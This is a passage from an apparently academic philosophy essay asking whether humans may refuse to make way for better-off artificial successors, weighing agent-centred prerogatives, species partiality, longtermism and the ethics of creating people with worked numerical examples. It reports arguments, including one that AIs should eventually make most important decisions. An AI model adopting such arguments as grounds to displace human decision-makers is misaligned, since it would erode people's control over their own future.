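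Savulescu later helped to develop a weaker kind of partiality. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine a burning building from which you can save either a human or a benevolent alien with all the capacities of a person, but not both. If the human is permanently unconscious, they think you must save the alien. If the human is also a person, they find it at least plausible that you may save the human. They suggest this might be because humans share the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons.

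But they think this reason applies only once you have met your more stringent duties to persons who aren't human. It could break a tie between a human and an alien, but it wouldn't let Ana multiply her fellow owners' losses by anything like 40. The reason may also weaken over time. Artificial children wouldn't share humanity's biological past, but they could grow up in its culture and help make its later history.

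Pugh and colleagues also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. On his view, we might have reason to keep the Great Pyramid even if we could build a finer one on the same spot, and a family might have reason to keep a shabby old table because of the conversations they had around it. Cohen thought that we have reason to preserve human beings partly because they are valuable and partly because "they are us".

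Cohen's argument fits the making-way case better than Williams's does, because it doesn't depend on an attack. But gradual replacement wouldn't destroy any existing person the way building the new pyramid would destroy the old one, so Cohen's bias would have to apply to the species itself, not only to its members. He also allowed that a large enough gain in value could justify replacement, and Shiller expects a large gain.

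### Permission, duty or preference

Some opponents of succession say they simply prefer their own kind. They wouldn't have their relatives killed or sterilised to make room for kinder and happier strangers, and they feel the same way about their species. They say biology gave them this preference and it needs no deeper justification. But the example is persuasive in large part because it involves killing and sterilising, which would be just as shocking if the victims were strangers. If no one is killed or sterilised, the preference is more like wanting grandchildren who are related to you by blood. There is nothing shameful about that preference, but it explains why people would refuse to be replaced without showing that they are permitted to refuse.

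A feeling of kinship also doesn't show that a relationship matters morally. McMahan describes experiments in which people were told, sometimes falsely, that they belonged to a group who overestimated the number of dots on a screen, and this was enough to make them favour other members of the group. For a similar reason, he doubts that Scheffler's personal point of view can justify partiality towards a nation. If caring more about some people were enough, racists could easily defend favouring their own race. A mother may put her son first because she is his mother, and she would have duties to him even if she didn't care about him.

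McMahan thinks that shared values could at most permit people to favour one another. Two philosophers who both value rational argument might be allowed to favour each other in some contexts. But they have no duty to do so, because either could escape such a duty by converting to mysticism.

He also shows why shared traits can't justify racism. The physical features that mark out a race don't matter, and the virtues that racists claim for their race are missing in some of its members and often found in outsiders. People who favour humans because of what humans are like face the same problem. All humans have bodies of flesh, but that hardly seems important, and Shiller's successors would share important traits such as love and creativity.

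A shared history may be a better reason for loyalty to our species, but ethnic groups have histories too, and Williams himself compared loyalty to the species with loyalty to an ethnic group. It is therefore hard to find a difference in principle that would justify loyalty to the species but rule out every form of ethnic loyalty. McMahan does think that members of a persecuted minority may favour one another, because they are united by the injustice they suffer. That reason would also apply to humans whom successors were driving from their homes, but not to humans whom Shiller had only asked to have fewer children.

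Loyalty could also be a duty. *Partiality Asymmetries and Morality's Harmonious Propensity* (Lange and Brandt 2023) counts both options and duties to favour people close to you as partiality. McMahan thinks that people owe gratitude to their nation for their language and much of what makes a decent life possible, and that they should preserve this inheritance and pass it on. One could argue that everyone owes humanity at least as much.

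But such a duty might not even count against succession. If the duty is to pass on humanity's achievements so that later generations can benefit, artificial children who read Homer and looked after the cathedrals might be suitable heirs.

Partiality may also be limited to the relationship that gives rise to it. In an example from *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, you have a special reason to promote a colleague's interests at work, but not when he takes a job elsewhere. If humans are connected because they depend on one another's farms and hospitals, they may have a special reason to look after the last generation. It is less clear that this would give them a reason to make sure there is another.

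### Harming outsiders for the sake of the group

If people may favour their own species, Kagan can ask whether they may also harm others for its sake. Suppose Ana may count all ten owners' losses 40 times when they keep their dam. By the symmetry condition, she may also count their gains 40 times when they attack the successors to get another dam. The harm she may do grows with the size of the group. She may inflict a loss of at most 40 for a gain of 1 to herself, but up to 40 million if she may favour a million humans who would each gain 1.

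People don't usually think that favouring their own country works like this. Goodin points out that states may put their citizens first when giving aid, but often have to be more careful about harming foreigners than about harming their own citizens. Under customary international law, a state may dam a river that lies wholly within its territory even if this harms its own citizens downstream, but it may not do this to foreigners if the river crosses a border. If successors had the standing of foreigners, humans could decline to give them electricity but couldn't cut off their water.

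McMahan draws a similar line within the family. You may buy your child an expensive present when the money would do more good elsewhere, and you may save your child instead of two strangers. But you may not kill an innocent child to get organs for two of your own children. He expects these restrictions to be stronger for nations, because the ties between their members are weaker. The ties between all humans are presumably weaker still.

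These examples show that people commonly combine favouritism with a strict rule against harming outsiders, but the examples don't give Kagan a reason for the rule.

Lazar disputes the rule itself. He thinks that if a meteor is about to kill five strangers, you ought to deflect it even if it will then kill one other person. He also thinks that if one meteor is falling towards five strangers and another towards your daughter, and you can deflect either one harmlessly but not both, you ought to save your daughter. It seems to follow that you ought to deflect a meteor from your daughter even if it will then kill a stranger. He illustrates the reasoning with weights of 1,100 for saving your daughter, 1,050 for saving the five, and 1,000 for not killing the stranger.

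If Lazar is right, Kagan's suspicion is partly justified, since a special relationship can sometimes outweigh the duty not to kill. But Lazar doesn't think such a relationship permits you to intentionally kill one innocent person as a means of helping another. He also argues only from close relationships, such as those between parents and children, friends, or soldiers who fight together. You have no such relationship with most humans, let alone with those who might be born in five hundred years. So his argument might support a permission to harm a successor to save your daughter, but not to harm one so that humanity can continue.

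The argument is also much stronger if saving your daughter is a duty. Lazar admits that it faces a problem if you are merely permitted to save her. In his example, you may deflect two meteors from ten people even if this kills two others. If a third meteor is falling towards you, and you can save either yourself or the ten, you may save yourself. But you surely may not kill two people to save yourself. His explanation is that a duty to die for the ten would make you a means of saving them, while a duty not to kill the two doesn't make you a means to anything.

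A reply to Kagan needs a reason of this kind, one that supports refusing a sacrifice without equally supporting harm. A consequentialist will reject it, along with the claim that people are more than sites for value. But anyone who accepts it should be careful about claiming that humans have a duty to keep their species going. If that duty were strong enough to outweigh all the good that successors would enjoy, it might also be strong enough to justify killing some of those successors. People who claim only a permission can say that nobody has to serve as a means to a better world, which doesn't justify attacking anyone.

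## How much successors could lose before the permission runs out

If M is 40, humans may keep a dam worth 10 to them as long as the successors would lose no more than 400 without it. But the successors might multiply, or become capable of happier lives, until they stood to lose a million. M would then have to be at least 100,000 for humans to be permitted to keep the dam, even though it would still be worth only 10 to them.

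An M that large makes Kagan's dilemma much worse. Under the symmetry condition, humans could gain a second dam by destroying successors who stood to lose a million. They could also treat one another this way. If dying is a loss of 100, someone with an M of 100,000 could kill a thousand people to gain a single unit of well-being. A ban on harming would rule out the killings. But the prerogative would still be hard to distinguish from egoism, because the same person could let a thousand people die to avoid losing that unit, perhaps by missing a concert.

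A million is also a low figure by the standards of recent work on the far future. In *What does the future ask of us?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that at least ten thousand trillion people could still live if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always supports at least a billion people. That is more than a million for each person now alive. In *Summary*, a digest of another of Mogensen's papers, Southan writes that we would have to weigh our own lives a hundred million times as heavily as a future life to favour our own interests over those of future people.

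How much of this would be lost depends on what a refusal prevents. If humans refuse to make way this century but their grandchildren make way in the next, the loss is only the difference between one century of human lives and one century of better lives. A single couple's refusal would lose even less. But Shiller bases his case on all the generations that follow. If people could create a lasting utopia, he argues, its advantages would keep accruing, which would strengthen the reason to create it. The loss becomes enormous if a refusal permanently prevents that future, or if every generation uses the same permission.

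### A multiplier that grows with the sacrifice

M could vary with the size of the sacrifice, an idea the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Tim Mulgan, Frances Kamm and Theron Pummer. This partly answers the worry that no fixed M gives believable results in every case, though it doesn't remove Kagan's dilemma. A fixed M large enough to let you keep your legs when twenty strangers would otherwise lose theirs would also let you avoid a headache when twenty strangers would otherwise have one. Mulgan calls a relationship in which M varies with the sacrifice non-proportional, and argues in his thesis that adding it improves Scheffler's theory.

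Suppose M is four times what humans would lose. They would lose 10 by giving up the dam, so M is 40, as before. If they stood to lose 20, M would be 80, and they could refuse until the successors' loss passed 1,600. Doubling the sacrifice therefore quadruples the loss that humans may let others suffer to avoid it. But the permission still runs out. If the successors would lose a million, humans could refuse only if they would lose at least 500 themselves.

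This rule could also protect humans less than a fixed M would in the making-way case, since Shiller expects the last generations to live in relative comfort. If he is right, and those generations would lose only 2, M would be 8 and they could refuse only while the successors stood to lose no more than 16. With a fixed M of 40, the limit would be 80.

Scheffler's rationale might explain why M should grow. Most people would put up with a headache to spare a few strangers the same, but hardly anyone would give up their legs to save the legs of a few strangers. If a prerogative reflects how much more we care about our own lives than an impartial count would warrant, it should be larger where that difference is larger. Kagan will say, as he did about the original prerogative, that the mere fact that we care is no reason for a permission. A consequentialist can add that an impartial count already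 treats losing your legs as far worse than a headache, and ask why the size of the loss should be counted again.

A better answer appeals to autonomy by distinguishing losses that take away a person's power to lead the life they have chosen from losses that are only unpleasant. This distinction would justify a large M for a couple who had built their lives around having a human child, and a small M for a town that could buy its electricity elsewhere. The answer still relies on the disputed claim that authority over your own life includes authority to do less good than you could.

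### Sacrifices that nobody has to make

Perhaps you never have to accept certain losses, however much others would gain. The encyclopedia gives the example of being tortured to death, which you might be free to refuse even if many people would die as a result. You could refuse such a loss whether the successors stood to lose 400 or a million.

The view that people aren't mere sites for value offers a rationale for an unlimited permission, since someone who had to accept torture whenever the total was large enough would seem to exist for the sake of the total. But it is hard to say where the unlimited permission begins. If it begins at a loss of 1,000, someone could refuse to lose 1,000 even to save a whole civilisation, yet may have to accept a loss of 999 for the sake of others. And if the permission depends only on the size of the loss, the symmetry condition would let you destroy a civilisation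 to escape torture. An unlimited prerogative therefore needs a restriction against harm even more than a limited one does.

It also gives humans less than they might hope. It could cover people whom successors wanted to kill to make room, but nobody dies early when humans make way. A few people might find it unbearable never to have a human child, and they could perhaps refuse whatever the stakes, but people who would only have quite liked a child could not.

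A different kind of limit would cap the total that people have to give up over their lives. The successors' needs might never end, so that humans who handed over one dam would soon be asked for the next. Suppose each dam is worth 10 to humans and 500 to successors. With a fixed M of 40, humans would have to hand over every dam they owned, because each is worth more than 40 times as much to the successors as to them.

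The simplest remedy is to cap the total sacrifice. But according to the encyclopedia, someone who had reached the cap wouldn't have to spend even a dollar to save a drowning child. Pummer's alternative is to let the permission grow stronger as a person's sacrifices add up. Suppose M is four times the total that humans will have given up. For the first dam, M is 40, so their loss of 10 counts as 400. That is less than 500, so they must hand the dam over. For the second dam, their total would be 20 and M would be 80, so their loss of 10 would count as 800 and they could keep it.

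This can be justified even if no particular dam is special, because people care how their lives go as a whole, and a series of small sacrifices can ruin a life as surely as one large one. But the same reasoning can work against humans. According to the encyclopedia, a person who has repeatedly and wrongly favoured themselves may have a weaker permission now, much as some people feel on retirement that it is time to give something back. If humans had refused every easy request from successors for a century, they might have to agree to a harder one.

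### Do prerogatives give way when enough is at stake?

Longtermists think people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that one needn't be a consequentialist to agree. They hold that you ought to choose an option close to the best one whenever a great deal of value is at stake, no serious restriction forbids it, and any prerogatives to do otherwise are comparatively minor. They think these conditions hold for the most important decisions people now face, such as where to give money and which career to choose.

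They support the principle with the example of war. They find it plausible that in such an emergency people lose their ordinary permission to consume luxuries, to live with their families and even to avoid significant risks to their lives. The principle also allows exceptions. Perhaps you may always save your own child, whatever else is at stake.

Anyone who accepts a finite M already agrees that prerogatives give way at some point. It is harder to say whether giving up human children counts as a minor sacrifice. Shiller, who thinks the sacrifice would be comparatively small, could say that it does. A couple who longed for a human child would disagree, and the example of war doesn't prove them wrong. Soldiers leave their families hoping to come back to them, but the last human generation would have no human children to come back to. Greaves and MacAskill write that it is "possible, but far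 from obvious" that effects on the far future matter most when people decide whether to have a child.

They also don't excuse violence by successors. They think that serious restrictions may be absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of good. Their principle threatens humanity's permission to refuse replacement, but it wouldn't permit anyone to force humans to step aside.

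Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle itself. He uses an example from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and to rescue him you must interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think you ought to rescue Jones no matter how many viewers would be annoyed. But Mogensen argues that if there are enough viewers, their enjoyment adds up to more value than Jones's relief. You may therefore do less than the best however much value is at stake.

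Heikkiken also traces the conflict between longtermism and views like Scanlon's to this principle, and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against such views than to accommodate them. Greaves and MacAskill try to argue against them with examples, such as that many people had a duty to fight in the Second World War, even though one more Briton joining the army made only a tiny difference to anyone else's prospects. They concede that their examples don't involve passing up a chance to save many identified lives.

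The case of Jones would help humans if the successors' million were made up of tiny benefits. Suppose a million successors would each enjoy slightly brighter colours if humans gave up the electricity that runs their hospital. Humans could reasonably refuse, even though the total benefit would be large. But if ten thousand successors would die without the electricity, each would have as serious a claim as Jones. Mogensen accepts that weighing large benefits against trivial ones isn't the central issue in the dispute about the far future.

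Charlotte Unruh objects more generally that our duty to help others may be limited from the start. On her suggestion, we have to help often enough but have no general duty to do what is best, so we don't need a prerogative to excuse us from one. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes this objection and disputes it with a case in which a stranger is drowning and your finger rests on a button that will send a robot lifeguard. It would hardly be decent to lift your finger without pressing, on the grounds that you are committed to music instead. Perhaps you could press a different button that supported the arts, but if the first button would prevent a genocide, you would have to press that one.

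The reply is convincing when applied to people who are drowning or successors who are about to lose their power, where a permission to neglect them must depend on how much you would lose by helping and how much they would lose if you didn't. But it doesn't yet show that you must press a button that would bring a stranger into existence.

### Shiller's two principles

Shiller's case for replacement rests on his Future Beneficence Principle, which he pairs with a Future Nonmaleficence Principle. The Nonmaleficence Principle forbids us to improve our own well-being if future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist. Many people who doubt that we must benefit future generations accept this principle, because it explains why we shouldn't heat the planet for our own economic gain. Shiller offers two arguments that anyone who accepts it should also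 accept the Beneficence Principle.

It is hard to find a relevant difference between lowering future well-being and failing to raise it. A large choice about energy or population changes who meets whom and when they have children, so in time it leads to entirely different people. Neither policy therefore lowers the well-being of any particular person in the distant future. On Shiller's account, a duty not to lower future well-being can then only be a duty not to choose the lower level over the higher one, which amounts to a duty to choose the higher. He also doubts that we can appeal to the direction in which history was already going, since there may be no such direction apart from what we decide.

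His other argument is that almost every important policy will have both good and bad effects in the distant future. If we had a strong reason to avoid the bad effects but no reason to bring about the good ones, we might have to reject policies that would do far more good than harm. To avoid this, we must give some weight to benefits.

If both arguments work, humans who decline to create successors are in much the same position as humans who ruin the climate. A couple who have a human child instead of creating a successor choose the lower level of well-being, and once the difference is large enough, no reasonable value of M makes that choice permissible.

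### Whether anyone loses by not being created

The obvious reply is that no one exists to complain in the making-way case, so the loss is zero and humans may refuse whatever the value of M.

But the reply seems to excuse too much. Most of the people who will live on a hotter planet in three hundred years will owe their existence to the policies that heated it. If their lives are still worth living, they can't say that different policies would have left them better off, because they would never have been born. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that anyone who dismisses changes in who exists risks dismissing our duty to fight climate change too.

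Mogensen has a more careful version of the reply. He imagines a woman, Hiroko, who can conceive now and have a blind child, or wait a year for an infection to clear and have a different child who can see. He assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, and agrees it would be better for Hiroko to wait. But he thinks one can reasonably deny that she has to wait.

He defends this by changing her options. If Hiroko's only options were to have the blind child or no child, she would be permitted to have the blind child. If her only options were to have the sighted child or no child, she would be permitted to have none. Why must she have the sighted child rather than the blind one when she could have either? It can't be merely because that would be better, since having the sighted child would arguably also be better than having none, and she doesn't have to do that. It needn't depend on what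 she would lose either, because we can suppose that she would be equally content with any of these lives. Mogensen claims only that people who think Hiroko must wait need to explain why, not that this proves his conclusion.

Many people feel that Hiroko must wait for a sighted child, but Mogensen notices that this feeling weakens when the worse-off child would be normal. Hardly anyone thinks that a woman must delay pregnancy for a year to have a child with superhuman hearing. This supports humanity's permission to refuse, since a couple choosing between a human child and a successor are choosing between an ordinary life and an extraordinary one. But Mogensen doubts that normality can matter so much. If it doesn't, we might have to distrust either the feeling that Hiroko must wait or the feeling that nobody need wait for a superhuman child.

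Mogensen argues that the size of the difference in value doesn't matter. If Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may presumably do so repeatedly, and may resolve in advance to do so every time. With enough repetitions, the total difference would be as large as you like. If that is right, humans could decline to create successors whether those successors would gain 400 or a million.

One might doubt that permission to refuse each time implies permission to refuse every time. You may decline any one of your mother's invitations to lunch, but you shouldn't resolve to decline them all. If we must sometimes improve the lives of those who come after us, each human generation might be free to refuse even though humanity was not free to refuse forever. That would be awkward for humans, because no particular generation would ever have to accept replacement.

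Mogensen explains his view using Joshua Gert's distinction between the justifying and requiring strength of reasons. A reason has justifying strength if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and requiring strength if it can make it wrong not to act. You may miss lunch with a friend to save a stranger at great risk to your own life, so your reason to save the stranger has great justifying strength. But you may also stay at home playing video games instead of risking your life, so that reason has little requiring strength. Mogensen suggests that the goodness of a new life has justifying strength but no requiring strength. He also considers a version of the view on which we can still have a duty not to create a life full of suffering.

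This reverses the roles in Hurka and Shubert's account of prerogatives, where your own good only permits and other people's good requires. If the successors' good only permits humans to create them, humans don't need a prerogative to refuse, because there is no requirement for it to outweigh. The distinction also answers Shiller's second argument, which says that happy future lives must be able to justify a policy with some bad effects. They can do that without anyone having a duty to create them.

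The essay *in defense of stakes sensitivity* raises a doubt about the asymmetry. We can avoid creating a miserable child for that child's sake, even though the child will never exist, so why can't we create a happy child for that child's sake? Mogensen can agree that we can, since he accepts that there is a reason to do it. But he has to say that this reason can't require us to act, while the reason against creating a miserable child can. Most people's beliefs about having children support him, because they think a couple needn't have a happy child but mustn't knowingly have one whose life would be full of suffering. Their beliefs about the climate support him less if the people of a hotter world would still have lives worth living.

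Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, offers a way to condemn climate damage by appealing to what we owe particular people. One objection is that we can't wrong people who don't yet exist. Floris replies that the dead don't exist either, yet we can respect their wishes for their sake. Floris calls people who are sufficiently likely to exist "expected persons" and holds that they have some rights against us now, though weaker ones than living people have.

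On this account, whether successors have rights before anyone builds them seems to depend on how likely they are to exist. If humanity has firmly decided not to create them, they aren't expected persons, and I find it hard to see how the decision could violate their rights. But if engineers are certain to build them in thirty years, humans who use up the materials the successors will need to survive could already be wronging them. So the making-way case can turn into something like the keeping case before the first successor exists.

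### Keeping a share

Once successors exist, the limit on M applies to humans directly. But they have options between keeping everything and giving everything up. Suppose that M is 40 and that humans can also share the power from their dam, as follows.

| What humans do | Worth to humans | Worth to successors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the power | 10 | 0 |
| Share it | 9 | 380 |
| Hand it all over | 0 | 400 |

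Keeping everything passes the test when compared with handing everything over, because humans would lose 10 to spare the successors a loss of 400, which is exactly 40 times as much. But it fails when compared with sharing, because humans would lose only 1 by sharing and would spare the successors a loss of 380. Humans would need an M of 380 to justify keeping everything.

Humans may stop at sharing, though. If they handed over the rest, they would lose another 9 and the successors would gain only 20 more, about 2.2 times as much. Handing everything over would still have the best outcome, with a total of 400 against 389, so humans need a prerogative to keep their share, but an M of 3 would be enough.

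This somewhat weakens Kagan's dilemma. With an M of 3, humans couldn't gain a dam worth 10 by destroying successors who would lose 400. The symmetry condition would still let humans seize a similar share of the successors' power if it was worth 9 to humans and 20 to the successors. Seizing it may be theft, and could even involve a death, but it is a much smaller wrong than the one the pure-cost prerogative permitted when M was 40.

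The arrangement is less secure than it looks, because humans can't fix their share as a percentage. Suppose that all the power is worth a million to successors, and that the humans' share would still be worth only 5 per cent of that to successors. Humans would be keeping something worth 9 to them while successors lost 50,000, which is more than 5,000 times as much. With an M of 40, humans could keep it only if successors lost no more than 360.

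The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a similar division of space in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post which they wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog argues that wise and well-tested AIs should eventually make most of the important decisions, but offers a compromise to those who fear that the results would seem alien to humans. Current human values would govern the surrounding region of space, and distant regions would be used to produce as much value as possible. The essay is mainly about who should make decisions. It doesn't propose that humans die out, though it suggests that the successors of the far future might be vast numbers of happy digital minds.

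The part of the bargain that gives successors the distant galaxies is easy to defend if they already exist and want to go. Humans would lose very little by giving up galaxies they will never visit, and no plausible value of M would justify keeping others out to avoid so small a loss. If nobody who wants those galaxies exists yet, the answer again depends on whether those who are never created lose anything. On Mogensen's view, humans could leave distant space empty. But a few existing successors might want descendants as much as any human couple does, and they would lose something if they couldn't have them.

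The question is harder for nearby resources. Even one solar system could be worth an enormous amount to beings who need few resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's light falls on the Earth, so humans could let successors use nearly all the rest and hardly notice. If humans claimed the whole solar system because it was a tiny part of the universe, they would be making the same mistake as the owners who claimed 5 per cent of the power. Their claim depends on how much their part would be worth to the successors and how much humans would lose without it. By that test, they would have a much better case for keeping the Earth.

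Even that case could weaken if the successors found ways to get more and more from a planet. Pummer's suggestion would help humans here, since they could point to everything they had already given up. They might also want the successors to promise never to ask for the rest. But on Scheffler's hybrid view, the successors may break their promise whenever breaking it would have the best outcome, so humans would still be relying on a restriction against breaking promises.
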